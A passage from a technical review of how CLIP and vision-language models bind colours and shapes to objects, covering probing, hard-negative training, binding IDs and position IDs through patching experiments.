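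Two months later, *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak et al., 2022) tested binding with rendered scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. With one object in the image and five labels to choose from, CLIP was right 92% of the time on the largest test split. In the two-object version, an image might show a red cube and a yellow sphere, and the labels would be "red cube", the swapped combinations "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and two random others. Accuracy on the same split fell to 31%, which Lewis and colleagues describe as close to the 20% chance level.

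A model that encodes only a bag of concepts would reject the two random labels, since each usually contains a colour or shape that is absent, and then guess among the remaining three, for an accuracy of about 33%. Only 1.5% of CLIP's mistakes had both the colour and the shape wrong, which also fits this account.

The fit isn't perfect, because accuracy was 7% on a smaller split with only two correct labels. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, object that the test is unfair to a model that learned to match whole captions to whole scenes. If the image shows a red cube and a yellow sphere, "yellow cube" mentions something about each object, while "red cube" leaves out the sphere, so CLIP may have a reason to choose the wrong label.

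Lewis and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on the two-object scenes. Its accuracy rose from 27% to 87% on the combinations it had trained on, but dropped to 0.25% on combinations that were never correct answers during training. They also replaced the text encoder with explicitly compositional models, including one that uses role vectors as Smolensky proposed, and fitted these to CLIP's fixed image vectors. None did better than about chance on new combinations. These results made it plausible that the image vectors contained no binding information.

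### Binding inside each encoder

Koishigarina and colleagues tested this possibility by examining each encoder separately. They used scenes with two objects and captions that name both, so a swapped caption contains the same words. For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe on CLIP's vectors. The probe for cubes, for instance, predicts the cube's colour and has to ignore the other object's colour. They tested the probes on pairs of coloured objects that were absent from the training set.

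| | Rendered shapes (CLEVR) | Coloured animals (PUG:SPARE) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP chooses the correct caption over the swapped one | 58% | 50% |
| Colour probe on image vectors | 96% | 95% |
| Colour probe on caption vectors | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP chooses the correct caption after a linear map (LABCLIP) | 95% | 94% |

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with random guessing among eight colours, which gives 12%. That baseline is too low, because a vector that recorded only which colours were present would still let the probe guess between two of them. It would then score about 50% on the animals and 56% on the shapes, where both objects sometimes share a colour. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to report the colours in a scene without linking them to objects, and probes on those encoders reached 66% for images of the shapes and 85% for their captions. The evidence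 for binding in the image vectors is therefore strong, but the captions' perfect score is weaker evidence than it first appears.

A search task like the one Campbell and colleagues gave to VLMs supports the result for images. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vector detected a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. When CLIP compared the same images with written captions, it performed at chance. But the image vector loses information as scenes fill up. The colour probe's accuracy on image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, while its accuracy on caption vectors stayed above 80%.

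LABCLIP, the linear map in the last row of the table, changes CLIP's score from $v^{\top}u$ to $v^{\top}Au$. Koishigarina and colleagues kept both encoders fixed and trained only $A$, starting from the identity matrix. For every true caption, they added a wrong one with the colours swapped.

The result rules out the exact additive code. If the two captions had the same vector $u$, $Au$ would also be the same for both, so no matrix $A$ could separate them. Likewise, if two scenes with swapped colours had the same image vector $v$, every caption would score the same for both.

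So the information was present, but the two encoders stored it in different directions. The probe weights confirm this. On the rendered shapes, the weights for reading colours from image vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with those for reading them from caption vectors, and this rose to 0.75 after the map was applied. CLIP's objective rewards agreement between the encoders only where it helps to pick the right caption, and in ordinary batches agreement about binding rarely helps.

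LABCLIP has less effect on photographs. It raised accuracy on ARO's attribute test from 63% to 69%, and full fine-tuning of both encoders with similar training examples reached only 71%. LABCLIP also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects. The claim that CLIP already has the information it needs therefore rests mainly on synthetic scenes with a small vocabulary.

### Where the binding information is

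A probe can recover the bindings from CLIP's vectors almost perfectly, even if those vectors are nearly additive. In a follow-up, *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) estimated a vector for each colour, animal and coloured animal by averaging CLIP's vectors over the two-object scenes that contained it. The sum of the colour and animal vectors explained 71% of the variance in the image vectors and 84% in the caption vectors. The sum of the vectors for whole coloured animals explained 84% for images and 92% for captions.

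The binding information is in the difference between the two sums. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the colour and animal vectors from the image vectors, the accuracy of probes for individual colours and animals fell from 94% to 5%. The accuracy of probes for combinations of colour and animal fell only from 96% to 85%. Probes also identified these combinations with 71% accuracy from a randomly initialised image encoder, so some of this information is present in almost any large nonlinear network and needn't reflect what CLIP learned.

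This explains how the 2022 results and the probe results can both be right. Cosine similarity depends on the whole vector, most of which is additive and stays the same when two colours swap places. A probe can use the small remainder alone.

The remainder also seems to follow no general rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and objects, then tested them on scenes made entirely of colour-object combinations absent from the training data. The predicted vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes, with over 80% accuracy once the training data covered enough objects. But for CLIP's image vectors, accuracy on the right combinations never exceeded 20%. CLIP's vector for a red cube apparently includes a component, resembling a conjunctive code, that can't be worked out from its vectors for other red things and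 other cubes.

This would also explain why LABCLIP succeeded where Lewis and colleagues found failures. LABCLIP's tests held out pairs of coloured objects, so a red cube in a new pair had usually appeared in training beside something else, whereas Lewis and colleagues held out the red cube itself. The linear map can align the components for combinations it has trained on, but there is little reason to expect it to work for a new combination whose component is arbitrary.

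Single-vector models can encode which features belong to the same object. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small transformers from scratch with a CLIP-like objective, on scenes written as sequences of symbols. When trained on enough of the possible objects, the models matched scenes made entirely of unseen objects almost perfectly. This required training on about half of the objects when there were 400 possible, and about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. Formulas that multiply the vectors for an object's features predicted these models' embeddings well, but a purely additive formula failed to predict which features went together.

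A made-up example with single numbers shows why multiplication helps. Let red be 1, blue −1, square 1 and circle −1. Adding all four gives 0 for both arrangements. Multiplying within each object before adding gives

$$(1)(1) + (-1)(-1) = 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (-1)(1) + (1)(-1) = -2$$

for "red square, blue circle" and "blue square, red circle". The rule also gives a value for any new combination of known features, which a memorised component can't do. Smolensky's role vectors use multiplication for the same purpose. When Uselis and colleagues fitted the multiplicative formula to CLIP itself, it recovered colours and shapes but almost none of the combinations.

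### Training with hard negatives

Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed to fix CLIP by training it with alternatives that ordinary batches lack. For each caption, they generated a "hard negative", a wrong caption with the same words rearranged, and they also added images similar to the captioned one.

Suppose a true caption's scaled score $\tau S$ is 10 points above that of each of 100 unrelated captions. The loss is then $\log(1 + 100e^{-10})$, or about 0.005, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from these captions. Adding one swapped caption with the same score as the true one raises the loss to about 0.7, and the model can lower it again only by distinguishing the two captions.

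They fine-tuned CLIP this way on COCO and called the result NegCLIP. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 62% to 71% on ARO's attribute test, from 63% to 81% on relations, and from 46% to 86% on COCO word order, with little loss on standard image classification.

The size of these gains depends partly on the benchmark. Lewis and colleagues cite a finding by Hsieh and colleagues that such tests are "hackable", since many wrong captions are nonsense and a model can reject them without the image. No one needs a picture to doubt that the grass is eating the horse. Hsieh and colleagues built another benchmark, SugarCrepe, whose wrong captions are fluent and sensible. Koishigarina and colleagues report results for the same size of CLIP on both benchmarks, including a version of LABCLIP that they trained without swapped captions:

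| | ARO attributes | ARO relations | ARO word order (COCO) | SugarCrepe, swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63% | 63% | 48% | 62% |
| NegCLIP | 71% | 81% | 86% | 75% |
| LABCLIP | 69% | 82% | 81% | 74% |
| LABCLIP without hard negatives | 64% | 59% | 32% | 69% |

On ARO, nearly all of LABCLIP's improvement depends on hard negatives, which resemble the benchmark's own wrong captions. On SugarCrepe, more than half of the improvement remains without them. Hard negatives seem to teach some binding, but less than the improvement on ARO suggests.

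### Hard negatives in models that write answers

*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) also applies hard negatives, but to VLMs that generate text. Chodavarapu trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Idefics2-8B on multiple-choice questions with two wrong options each. For a colour question, one wrong option is the colour of another object in the scene. The training rewards the model for scoring the correct answer above each wrong one by a fixed margin.

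Chodavarapu's first implementation made two of the models worse. It scored each answer by averaging over the whole sequence, 97% of which was image placeholders, so the scores of right and wrong answers differed by only 0.004 on average, against a target margin of 0.5. A corrected version scored only the answer.

To find out what the models learned from the corrected version, Chodavarapu also ran the tests with a plain gray image in place of the real one. After training, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1% with the real images (not a significant change) and from 39.2% to 44.6% with the gray ones. It had mostly learned to guess better from the wording. Its accuracy on colour questions, the closest test of attribute binding, was 73.3% before training and 72.4% after. One group of questions, such as whether the man is wearing the pants or the pants are wearing the man, had the same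 flaw as the horse and grass example. Six models answered 66 to 95% of a larger set of these questions correctly without the image.

Spatial questions from CV-Bench, a separate benchmark, gave a better result. Chodavarapu asked each question with its two options in both orders, to cancel out any preference for one position:

| Model | Before training | Trained on all question types | Trained without spatial questions |
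|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8% | 85.9% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.8% | 69.8% | 66.1% |

Most of the gain required spatial questions in the training set, so it wasn't a general improvement in relating objects to their properties. The hard negatives may not have caused the gain either. On LLaVA-1.5 with Chodavarapu's own questions, training on the correct answers alone gave 51.3%, and adding the two loss terms that use the wrong answers gave 51.5%.

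LLaVA-NeXT learned something more general than a few phrases. After training only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right", it improved by 13 points on CV-Bench questions about "above" and "below", roughly two-thirds of the gain from training on every direction. But on true-or-false statements about spatial relations, even the version trained only on spatial questions gained just 3 points, and the other two models gained nothing.

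## Binding identifiers: vectors that tie an object to its description

CLIP has to fit every binding in a scene into one vector. The language model inside a VLM has a separate vector for each token, so it can represent "red" and "square" at different positions and mark both as belonging to the same object. Researchers first found these marks in text-only language models.

### Binding IDs in text

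Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. A model learns in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand and stores this in its weights. The link between Bob and Thailand appears only in the passage, so the model must represent it in its internal vectors.

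Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair an index $k$ (0 for Alice and France, 1 for Bob and Thailand) and adds a vector for that index to both tokens:

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $Z_{E_k}$ is the vector at the entity's token and $Z_{A_k}$ is the vector at the attribute's token. The content vectors $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ depend on the entity and attribute themselves (Bob, Thailand), while the binding vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ depend only on the index $k$. An entity and its attribute share an index, but their binding vectors may differ. The pair $[b_E(k), b_A(k)]$ is the binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute with the same index as Bob.

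This code is additive, so the model would lose the bindings if it added all the tokens together. The total would contain $b_A(0)$ and $b_A(1)$ regardless of which attribute each was attached to. Binding IDs work because each token keeps its own vector until the model looks one up. Smolensky's role vectors need multiplication because their bindings must remain recoverable after the vectors are added.

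The proposal makes two predictions, which Feng and Steinhardt tested mainly on LLaMA-30b with two pairs per passage. In each test they saved the model's vectors for the whole passage, changed some of them, kept the rest frozen and then asked a question. Freezing prevents later tokens from adjusting to the change.

**Factorizability** means that a token's vector contains only its own content and its index, with no information about its partner. If so, replacing the vector for "France" with the vector for the first country in another passage should make the model connect Alice with the new country, and it did. When the researchers replaced both Alice and France with a pair from another passage, the model answered correctly about the new person, and its answers about Alice were close to chance.

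**Position independence** means that the lookup depends on the index, not on the tokens' positions in the sequence. Rotary encoding makes this testable because it applies a token's position inside the attention computation rather than adding it to the residual stream. Feng and Steinhardt could therefore change a token's apparent position without changing its vector. They gradually swapped the positions of the two people, and the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, since a later position made a country a more likely answer whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias toward later tokens and correct for it when scoring answers.

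### Swapping two bindings

Neither test changes the binding vectors themselves. A researcher can't observe $b_A(0)$ or $b_A(1)$ directly, but can estimate the difference between them by comparing the same word in two passages, once as the second attribute and once as the first. The content cancels out:

$$\Delta_A = \left[f_A(a) + b_A(1)\right] - \left[f_A(a) + b_A(0)\right] = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

Feng and Steinhardt estimate this difference from the average over 500 samples, and call an edit that uses it a mean intervention. Suppose the passage is "The square is red. The circle is blue." The researcher adds $\Delta_A$ to the vector for "red" and subtracts it from the vector for "blue":

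| Token | Vector before | Vector after |
|---|---|---|
| square | $f_E(\text{square}) + b_E(0)$ | unchanged |
| red | $f_A(\text{red}) + b_A(0)$ | $f_A(\text{red}) + b_A(1)$ |
| circle | $f_E(\text{circle}) + b_E(1)$ | unchanged |
| blue | $f_A(\text{blue}) + b_A(1)$ | $f_A(\text{blue}) + b_A(0)$ |

When asked for the colour of the square, the model looks for the attribute with index 0, which is now blue. If the researcher also swaps the indices of "square" and "circle", the square and "red" both have index 1, and the model answers red again.

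The passages about people and countries gave this result. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still answered according to the original passage:

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' indices | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's indices | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy near zero means that the model reliably gave the other person's city. An edit that merely damaged the model would leave accuracy near 50%, because there are two possible answers. The last row is even harder to explain as damage, because two damaging edits would not cancel out. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

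Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they examined from two families, Pythia and LLaMA, and the swaps worked better in larger models. The vectors also carry over between tasks. In the countries task, with three pairs per passage, the researchers replaced the binding vectors with ones estimated from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own vectors and about 31% for random ones. Binding vectors also form a continuous space. Many mixtures of two vectors work as new IDs, but accuracy drops to about 50% if two objects get IDs that are too close together.

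However, Tulu-13b, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, did not use indices in a multiple-choice task where the options came before the question. Its vectors at the end of the word "Negative" already contained the letter of that option. Feng and Steinhardt call this strategy direct binding.

### Binding an object in an image to words about it

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, adapted these tests to LLaVA-OneVision-7B. In their Shapes task, an image shows two 3D objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube. The accompanying text says the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I, and the question is what the sphere contains. The text never mentions a sphere, so the model has to connect the sphere in the image with the words "green object", and those words with P.

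They extend the additive formula to an object's image tokens, its colour word and its item letter. Each has a content vector plus a binding vector for the same index $k$.

Patching an object in an image is more complicated than patching a word. LLaVA-OneVision encodes several crops of an image, so each object appears twice, each time as a block of 5 by 5 tokens. Saravanan and colleagues found that patching worked best with a margin of three tokens on every side, which makes each block 11 by 11. The rest of the procedure is the same as in the text experiments. The researchers replace the vectors for one kind of token with those from a second image and text with different objects, and freeze the patched vectors. They then ask the model what each of the four objects contains and compare the probabilities it assigns to the items.

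Suppose the second image has a cone in place of the first image's green sphere. Replacing the sphere's tokens with the cone's made the model answer that the cone contains P, as predicted. The cone need not be green, so the words "green object" may no longer describe anything in the image. The model therefore wasn't matching colours when it read the question. Replacing an item's tokens likewise made the model report the new letter for the same object.

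For the mean interventions, Saravanan and colleagues estimated the difference vectors from a separate set with other shapes (such as pyramids and toroids), other colours and lowercase letters. They then swapped indices in the original set. The table shows how often the model gave the original item:

| Indices swapped | Question about object 0 | Question about object 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
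| Objects | 0% | 5% |
| Items | 5% | 0% |
| Colour words | 100% | 100% |
| Objects and items | 100% | 95% |
| Objects, items and colour words | 100% | 95% |

Random vectors of the same length again changed nothing. The difference vectors came from shapes, colours and letters that never occur in the test images, so they can't contain much information about particular objects. This is good evidence that the marks are independent of content.

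The result for colour words is weaker. Saravanan and colleagues expected no change, because a question about the sphere goes from the sphere's index to the item's index without using the colour. But colour words with no index would give the same result, because the item letters already have their indices by the time of the edit, and frozen vectors can't be recomputed. All the questions named a shape. A question such as "What does the green object contain?" would have tested whether the colour word carries an index.

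The objects' fixed positions are a more serious limitation. Object 0 was always in one place and object 1 in another, so the difference vector for image tokens may simply be the difference between two locations. When image tokens come before the text, as they usually do in LLaVA-style prompts, they can't receive information from it, so the index has to come from the image rather than from the order in which the text mentions the objects. Saravanan and colleagues tested position independence by swapping the objects' places in the sequence, and the answers stayed correct. But the swap changes only the rotary position and doesn't remove any location information that the vision encoder added to the vectors. The next section covers evidence that VLMs do use image locations as indices.

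The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and images of two objects, with four shapes and six colours in total. The model answered every unedited question correctly, so the results concern successful binding and don't explain binding errors.

### Order of mention as the index

In text, the index might just be a count of objects in order of mention. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, tested this with passages that place seven things in seven lettered boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z. Each passage is followed by a question about what one box contains. They took the vector for the box's letter in the question from 1,000 passages and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lined up along the first direction in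 order of mention, regardless of their letters.

They then moved the vector for the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one passage the boxes contained, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. After one to six steps, the model answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, repeating the map and skipping the coat. Dai and colleagues attribute this to each place in the order occupying a range of values, so that two equal steps can land in the same range or one step can jump over a range.

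Adding words before the passage shifts the position of every token in it but doesn't change the order of the boxes. The direction correlated strongly with this order and almost not at all with the number of added words. This agrees with Feng and Steinhardt's position test, because the model can set the index from the order of mention when it reads the passage, and the vector keeps that index wherever a researcher moves it.

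A thing's value along this direction was strongly correlated with its box's value. The correlation was only slightly weaker when the passages merely mentioned apples and boxes without saying that one was in the other. Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly encodes order, not whether two things are related. A model may therefore number everything it reads and treat things with matching numbers as belonging together. They studied only the vectors in the question, so their work does not show how the model creates the numbers. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) treats binding IDs and the order direction as parts of the same mechanism, which it regards as the core of how language models keep track of entities in a text.

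### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

An index based on order has to stay precise as the list grows. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that it doesn't, and that language models combine it with two other ways of finding an answer:

- **Positional retrieval** finds the answer by the place of its group in the list, such as "the second pair".
- **Lexical retrieval** finds the group that contains the word in the question.
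- **Reflexive retrieval** uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer's own token.

Patching can separate them if each predicts a different answer. This example adapts their design to coloured shapes. In the original passage, the square is red, the circle blue, the star green and the cross yellow, and the question is what colour the cross is. In the counterfactual passage, the circle is red, the square green, the star blue and the cross yellow, and the question is what colour the square is. The researcher copies the last-token vector from the counterfactual run into the original run, just before the model retrieves the answer.

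| What the copied vector contains | Answer in the original passage |
|---|---|
| "Second pair" (positional) | blue |
| "Square" (lexical) | red |
| Pointer to "green" (reflexive) | green |
| Nothing relevant | yellow |

The reflexive pointer helps with questions whose answer comes earlier in the passage than the word they ask about. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because tokens can't attend to later ones. The model therefore can't work out who loves tea by searching for a token marked "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that it instead sets up a pointer to Tim in an earlier step. To check that their patch copied a pointer and not the finished answer, they used counterfactuals whose answer did not occur in the original passage. Patching at the layer before retrieval did not make the model give that answer, but patching one layer later did.

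The experiments covered nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2b with 20 groups, positional retrieval dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the indicated one, so the positional index was imprecise rather than missing. Lexical retrieval made up for this when the answer was the last item in its group, and reflexive retrieval did so when it was the first.

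They combined the three in a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three signals indicate. The positional term is a bell curve, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, so nearby groups also receive some of the score. The other two terms add to one group each. The weights $w$ and the width are fitted to the model's patched outputs. The fit of each version on one task, averaged over the three possible places of the answer within its group, was as follows, where 1 means identical probabilities:

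| Version of the formula | Similarity to Gemma-2-2b's outputs |
|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

Much of the gap between 0.95 and 0.44 that Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise comes from assuming that the index is exact. A blurred index alone reaches 0.76. The fit also describes cases where the patch makes the three signals point to different groups. In an ordinary passage they all point to the same group, so a sharp lexical signal can correct a vague positional one.

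With two objects, as in the Shapes task, every object is either first or last, the positions where positional retrieval works best. The near-perfect swaps in LLaVA-OneVision therefore don't show whether an index alone would be enough for ten objects. A blurred index should cause confusion between neighbours in a list, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested only text, and the objects in an image have no single order.

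### How training on images changes binding

Training on images may change the mixture. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen VLMs were better than the corresponding language models at finding information in long texts without images. On one text task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%.

To find out why, they trained a small 12-layer transformer from scratch. The context lists colour-shape pairs ("red triangle, blue circle"), a second list assigns an item to each shape, and the question gives a colour. For "blue", the model has to find the circle and then the circle's item. After training on text with up to eight pairs, the model's accuracy was perfect at that length but averaged only 37.2% on longer contexts.

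They then replaced the colour-shape list with images of the coloured shapes, passed through a fixed vision encoder and a trained projector. Next they brought text back, first mixed with images and then alone. Accuracy on longer text rose to 69.5%, even though the contexts still contained at most eight objects.

An image adds many tokens to the sequence, so the gain could come from practice with later positions. As a control, Buzeta and colleagues put 100 meaningless tokens, which the model could not attend to, between the pairs of a text:

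| Training | Accuracy on longer text contexts |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with meaningless tokens | 57.5% |
| Images, then text | 69.5% |
| Images, then text with meaningless tokens | 83.6% |

The comparison between 37.2% and 69.5% overstates the effect of the images. According to the paper's appendix, image training started from a model already trained with meaningless tokens and on a simpler task of matching colours to shapes. The fairer baseline is therefore 57.5%, which leaves a gain of 12 points. The standard errors are 6.8 points for that baseline and 3.3 for the image-trained models, so if the two groups were independent, the gain would be only about 1.6 standard errors. The extra matching task could also account for some of the gain.

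The evidence for a change of mechanism is clearer. Using the patching design from *Mixing Mechanisms*, Buzeta and colleagues found that the text-only models relied almost entirely on position, while the image-trained models relied on lexical retrieval, which they call symbolic binding. Probes and blocked attention connections showed how the two differ. In a text-only model, the question token "blue" matches "blue" in the context and copies its position. Separately, "circle" in the second list matches "circle" in the context and copies the position of its pair. The model then picks the item whose position matches, without the vector for "circle" ever containing the colour blue.

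In the image-trained models, the token for "circle" copies the colour from the token before it, so one vector contains both colour and shape. Some of these models pass the colour to the item and match it with the colour in the question. Others use the question's colour to find the shape, then match the shape with the item. Both methods work for a list of any length because neither depends on counting.

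Buzeta and colleagues suggest that images force this change because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position is useless as a key. They did not test this, for example by training on images with every object in a fixed place. The Shapes task put its shapes in fixed places, so an index could work there even in a model that otherwise binds by content.

In the full-size Qwen models the change is smaller. The ratio of symbolic to positional signal rose from 1.38 in Qwen2 to 1.50 in Qwen2-VL, from 1.22 in Qwen2.5 to 1.28 in Qwen2.5-VL, and from 1.82 in Qwen3 to 2.46 in Qwen3-VL. In Qwen3-VL, position still makes up about 29% of the two signals combined. The released versions differ in other parts of their training besides exposure to images, so these ratios can't show that the images caused the shift.

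## Position identifiers: image locations used as object indices

In the Shapes task, every object stayed in the same place, so the index that LLaVA-OneVision used could have been an abstract number or a location. Assouel and colleagues argue that VLMs use locations as indices. In their account, the image tokens of each object carry a vector for the object's place in the image, called a position ID, and the model uses it to look up the object's features. Like a binding ID in text, a position ID is supposed to be independent of content, so a red square and a blue circle would have the same position ID if they appeared in the same place.

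Their June 2025 preprint examined one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and described two stages of processing, with tentative evidence for an earlier stage. The 2026 conference version extends the work to seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families and describes three stages.

### Completing a description

The researchers used a scene description task. The image might show a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, and the text reads "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". The correct continuation is "green triangle". The text never mentions a triangle, so the model can't search the image for one. It has to work out which object is missing from the list. In Qwen2-VL this happens in three stages:

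1. **ID retrieval (layers 12–16).** At the tokens for "red square", attention heads match the words with the image tokens that have those features, and copy the position ID from there. The same happens for "blue circle".
2. **ID selection (layers 18–19).** At the final "a", other heads combine the IDs of the listed objects and produce the ID of the remaining one.
3. **Feature retrieval (layers 20–27).** A third group of heads uses this ID to attend to the triangle's image tokens and copies the triangle's colour and shape.

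If this is right, the last-token vector should encode the target's position before its colour, and representational similarity analysis supports this prediction. In Qwen2-VL, similarity between last-token vectors mainly reflected the target's position in layers 18–21 and its features in layers 23–26. At the commas after the listed objects, position was most prominent earlier, in layers 14–17. In the preprint, Assouel and colleagues also found that the ID selection heads attended mostly to the words describing the previous object, while the feature retrieval heads attended mostly to the image tokens of the object about to be named.

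### Three patching conditions

The researchers patched the outputs of individual heads to find which ones were responsible for each stage. If the original image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the text is "In this image there is a red square and a", the correct answer is "blue".

| Heads | Counterfactual image | Where the patch goes | What the copied output should contain | Predicted answer |
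|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | Square and circle have swapped places | The words "red square" | "Right", as the place of the listed object | red |
| ID selection | Square and circle have swapped places | The final "a" | "Left", as the place of the missing object | red |
| Feature retrieval | A green triangle replaces the circle | The final "a" | "Green" | green |

In the ID retrieval condition, the patch makes the model treat the object on the right as already listed. The ID selection heads should then select the left position, and the feature retrieval heads should retrieve the features of the red square there, so the model should repeat the object that the text has just named. In the ID selection condition, the patch supplies the left position directly.

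Each counterfactual image affects only one of the two kinds of head at the last token. When the square and circle swap places, the missing object is still a blue circle, so the feature retrieval heads still output "blue". When a triangle replaces the circle, the missing object is still on the right, so the ID selection heads' output stays the same.

The heads with high mediation scores appeared in the predicted order in all the models, but individual ID retrieval heads had small effects. In the six models other than Qwen2-VL, the strongest ID retrieval heads changed the logits by about 0.4 at most, while the strongest feature retrieval heads changed them by about 0.6 to 3.5. The lookup of listed objects therefore seems to be spread over many heads, and the evidence for any one of them is weaker.

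### Swapping two objects' position vectors

If the feature retrieval heads find an object by its place, the keys of its image tokens must contain that place. The researchers tested this with a plain question about the colour of a named shape. In the preprint, each image had four objects in a 2-by-2 grid. For two places A and B, the researchers averaged the difference between the keys at those places over many images, and used it to swap the two:

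$$K_A \leftarrow K_A + D_{A\to B}, \qquad K_B \leftarrow K_B - D_{A\to B}$$

Averaging over images removes information about colour and shape, as in Feng and Steinhardt's mean interventions, so the edit should change only position information. When the researchers applied it in layers 21–28 of Qwen2-VL, the model gave the other object's colour in 93 to 99% of cases. The edit had much less effect when applied in earlier layers or in all layers at once.

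The conference version reports that the swap was highly effective in six models, but the researchers doubled the difference vector in those tests. Doubling it pushes the keys past the values they would have at the other location, so the preprint's unscaled edit is the cleaner test. Both versions edit the keys before the model applies its rotary position code, so the location signal must already be in the image tokens' vectors. A later section covers where that signal comes from.

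### Relative or absolute places

A position ID could stand for a fixed spot in the image or for a place within the arrangement of objects. To distinguish these, Assouel and colleagues placed a 2-by-2 block of objects in a 3-by-3 grid, varying which corner of the grid the block occupied. One object is always in the centre of the grid, but its place in the block changes. For example, it is the bottom-right object when the block is at the top left, and the top-left object when the block is at the bottom right. An absolute code should represent the central object the same way in every image, while a relative code should represent it differently depending on its place in the block.

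The Qwen models' vectors clearly followed the relative pattern. The difference was less pronounced in the LLaVA-1.5 models. The researchers suggest this may be because those models use different position embeddings or were trained on much less data.

The researchers also used patching to test whether the position IDs are absolute or relative. In the first image, the object missing from the text is at the centre of the image and the bottom right of its block. In the second image, the block is elsewhere, and the text leaves out two objects, one at the centre of the image and one at the bottom right of the block. They copied the output of the ID selection heads from the first image to the second. The model should then name the central object if its code is absolute and the bottom-right one if it is relative. The results matched the similarity analysis, with relative coding clearer in Qwen than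 in LLaVA.

The IDs also seem to have an order. When the preprint's model had to list four objects in a regular grid, it went left to right and top to bottom in every test image. With irregular arrangements, it only tended to do so. Swapping an object's position vector with the one for the first place made the model name that object first every time. Some heads attended to the next object in reading order while the text was still describing the current one.

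### Photographs, spatial questions and counting

Grids of coloured shapes are easy cases, so the researchers repeated the test on 200 photorealistic renderings of two coloured animals in settings such as a beach or a museum. They estimated a vector for each position ID by averaging head outputs over many examples with that ID, then edited the heads' output $o_h$:

$$\tilde{o}_h = o_h + \alpha\,(d_{\text{target}} - d_{\text{original}})$$

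For feature retrieval heads they edited the queries instead. If the model was about to describe the animal on the right, adding "left" and subtracting "right" should make it describe the one on the left. The edits worked in more than 79% of cases for each kind of head in every model. That figure comes from the best setting found in a search over values of $\alpha$ and the number of edited heads, so it measures the best performance found, not typical performance.

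The object IDs in ordinary COCO photographs aren't known in advance, so the researchers used the order in which the model listed the objects. They averaged the output of the ID selection heads just before the model named its first object, across many photographs, and inserted this average when the model was about to name the second object in a new photograph. They predicted that the model would name the first object again, and this often happened in the two LLaVA-1.5 and three Qwen2.5-VL models tested. Because the first objects appear in different places in different photographs, the average may represent "first in the list" as much as any particular location.

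The IDs also transfer between tasks. The researchers estimated them from scene description and added them to the ID selection heads while the model answered questions such as "What is the color of the object that is directly left of the circle?" Accuracy rose in all five models that had room to improve. However, the edit used the ID of the correct object, so it in effect supplied the answer's location. The result shows that the feature retrieval heads can use the same IDs in both tasks, but not that a model computes these IDs itself when it answers a spatial question.

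For counting, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to list three to eight objects and then give the total. Removing the 250 heads with the highest mediation scores, out of 2,560, reduced accuracy to 0%, while removing the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it near 70%. The model had to describe every object before counting, so the high-scoring heads may matter for listing the objects rather than counting them.

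### Weaker position IDs when objects share features

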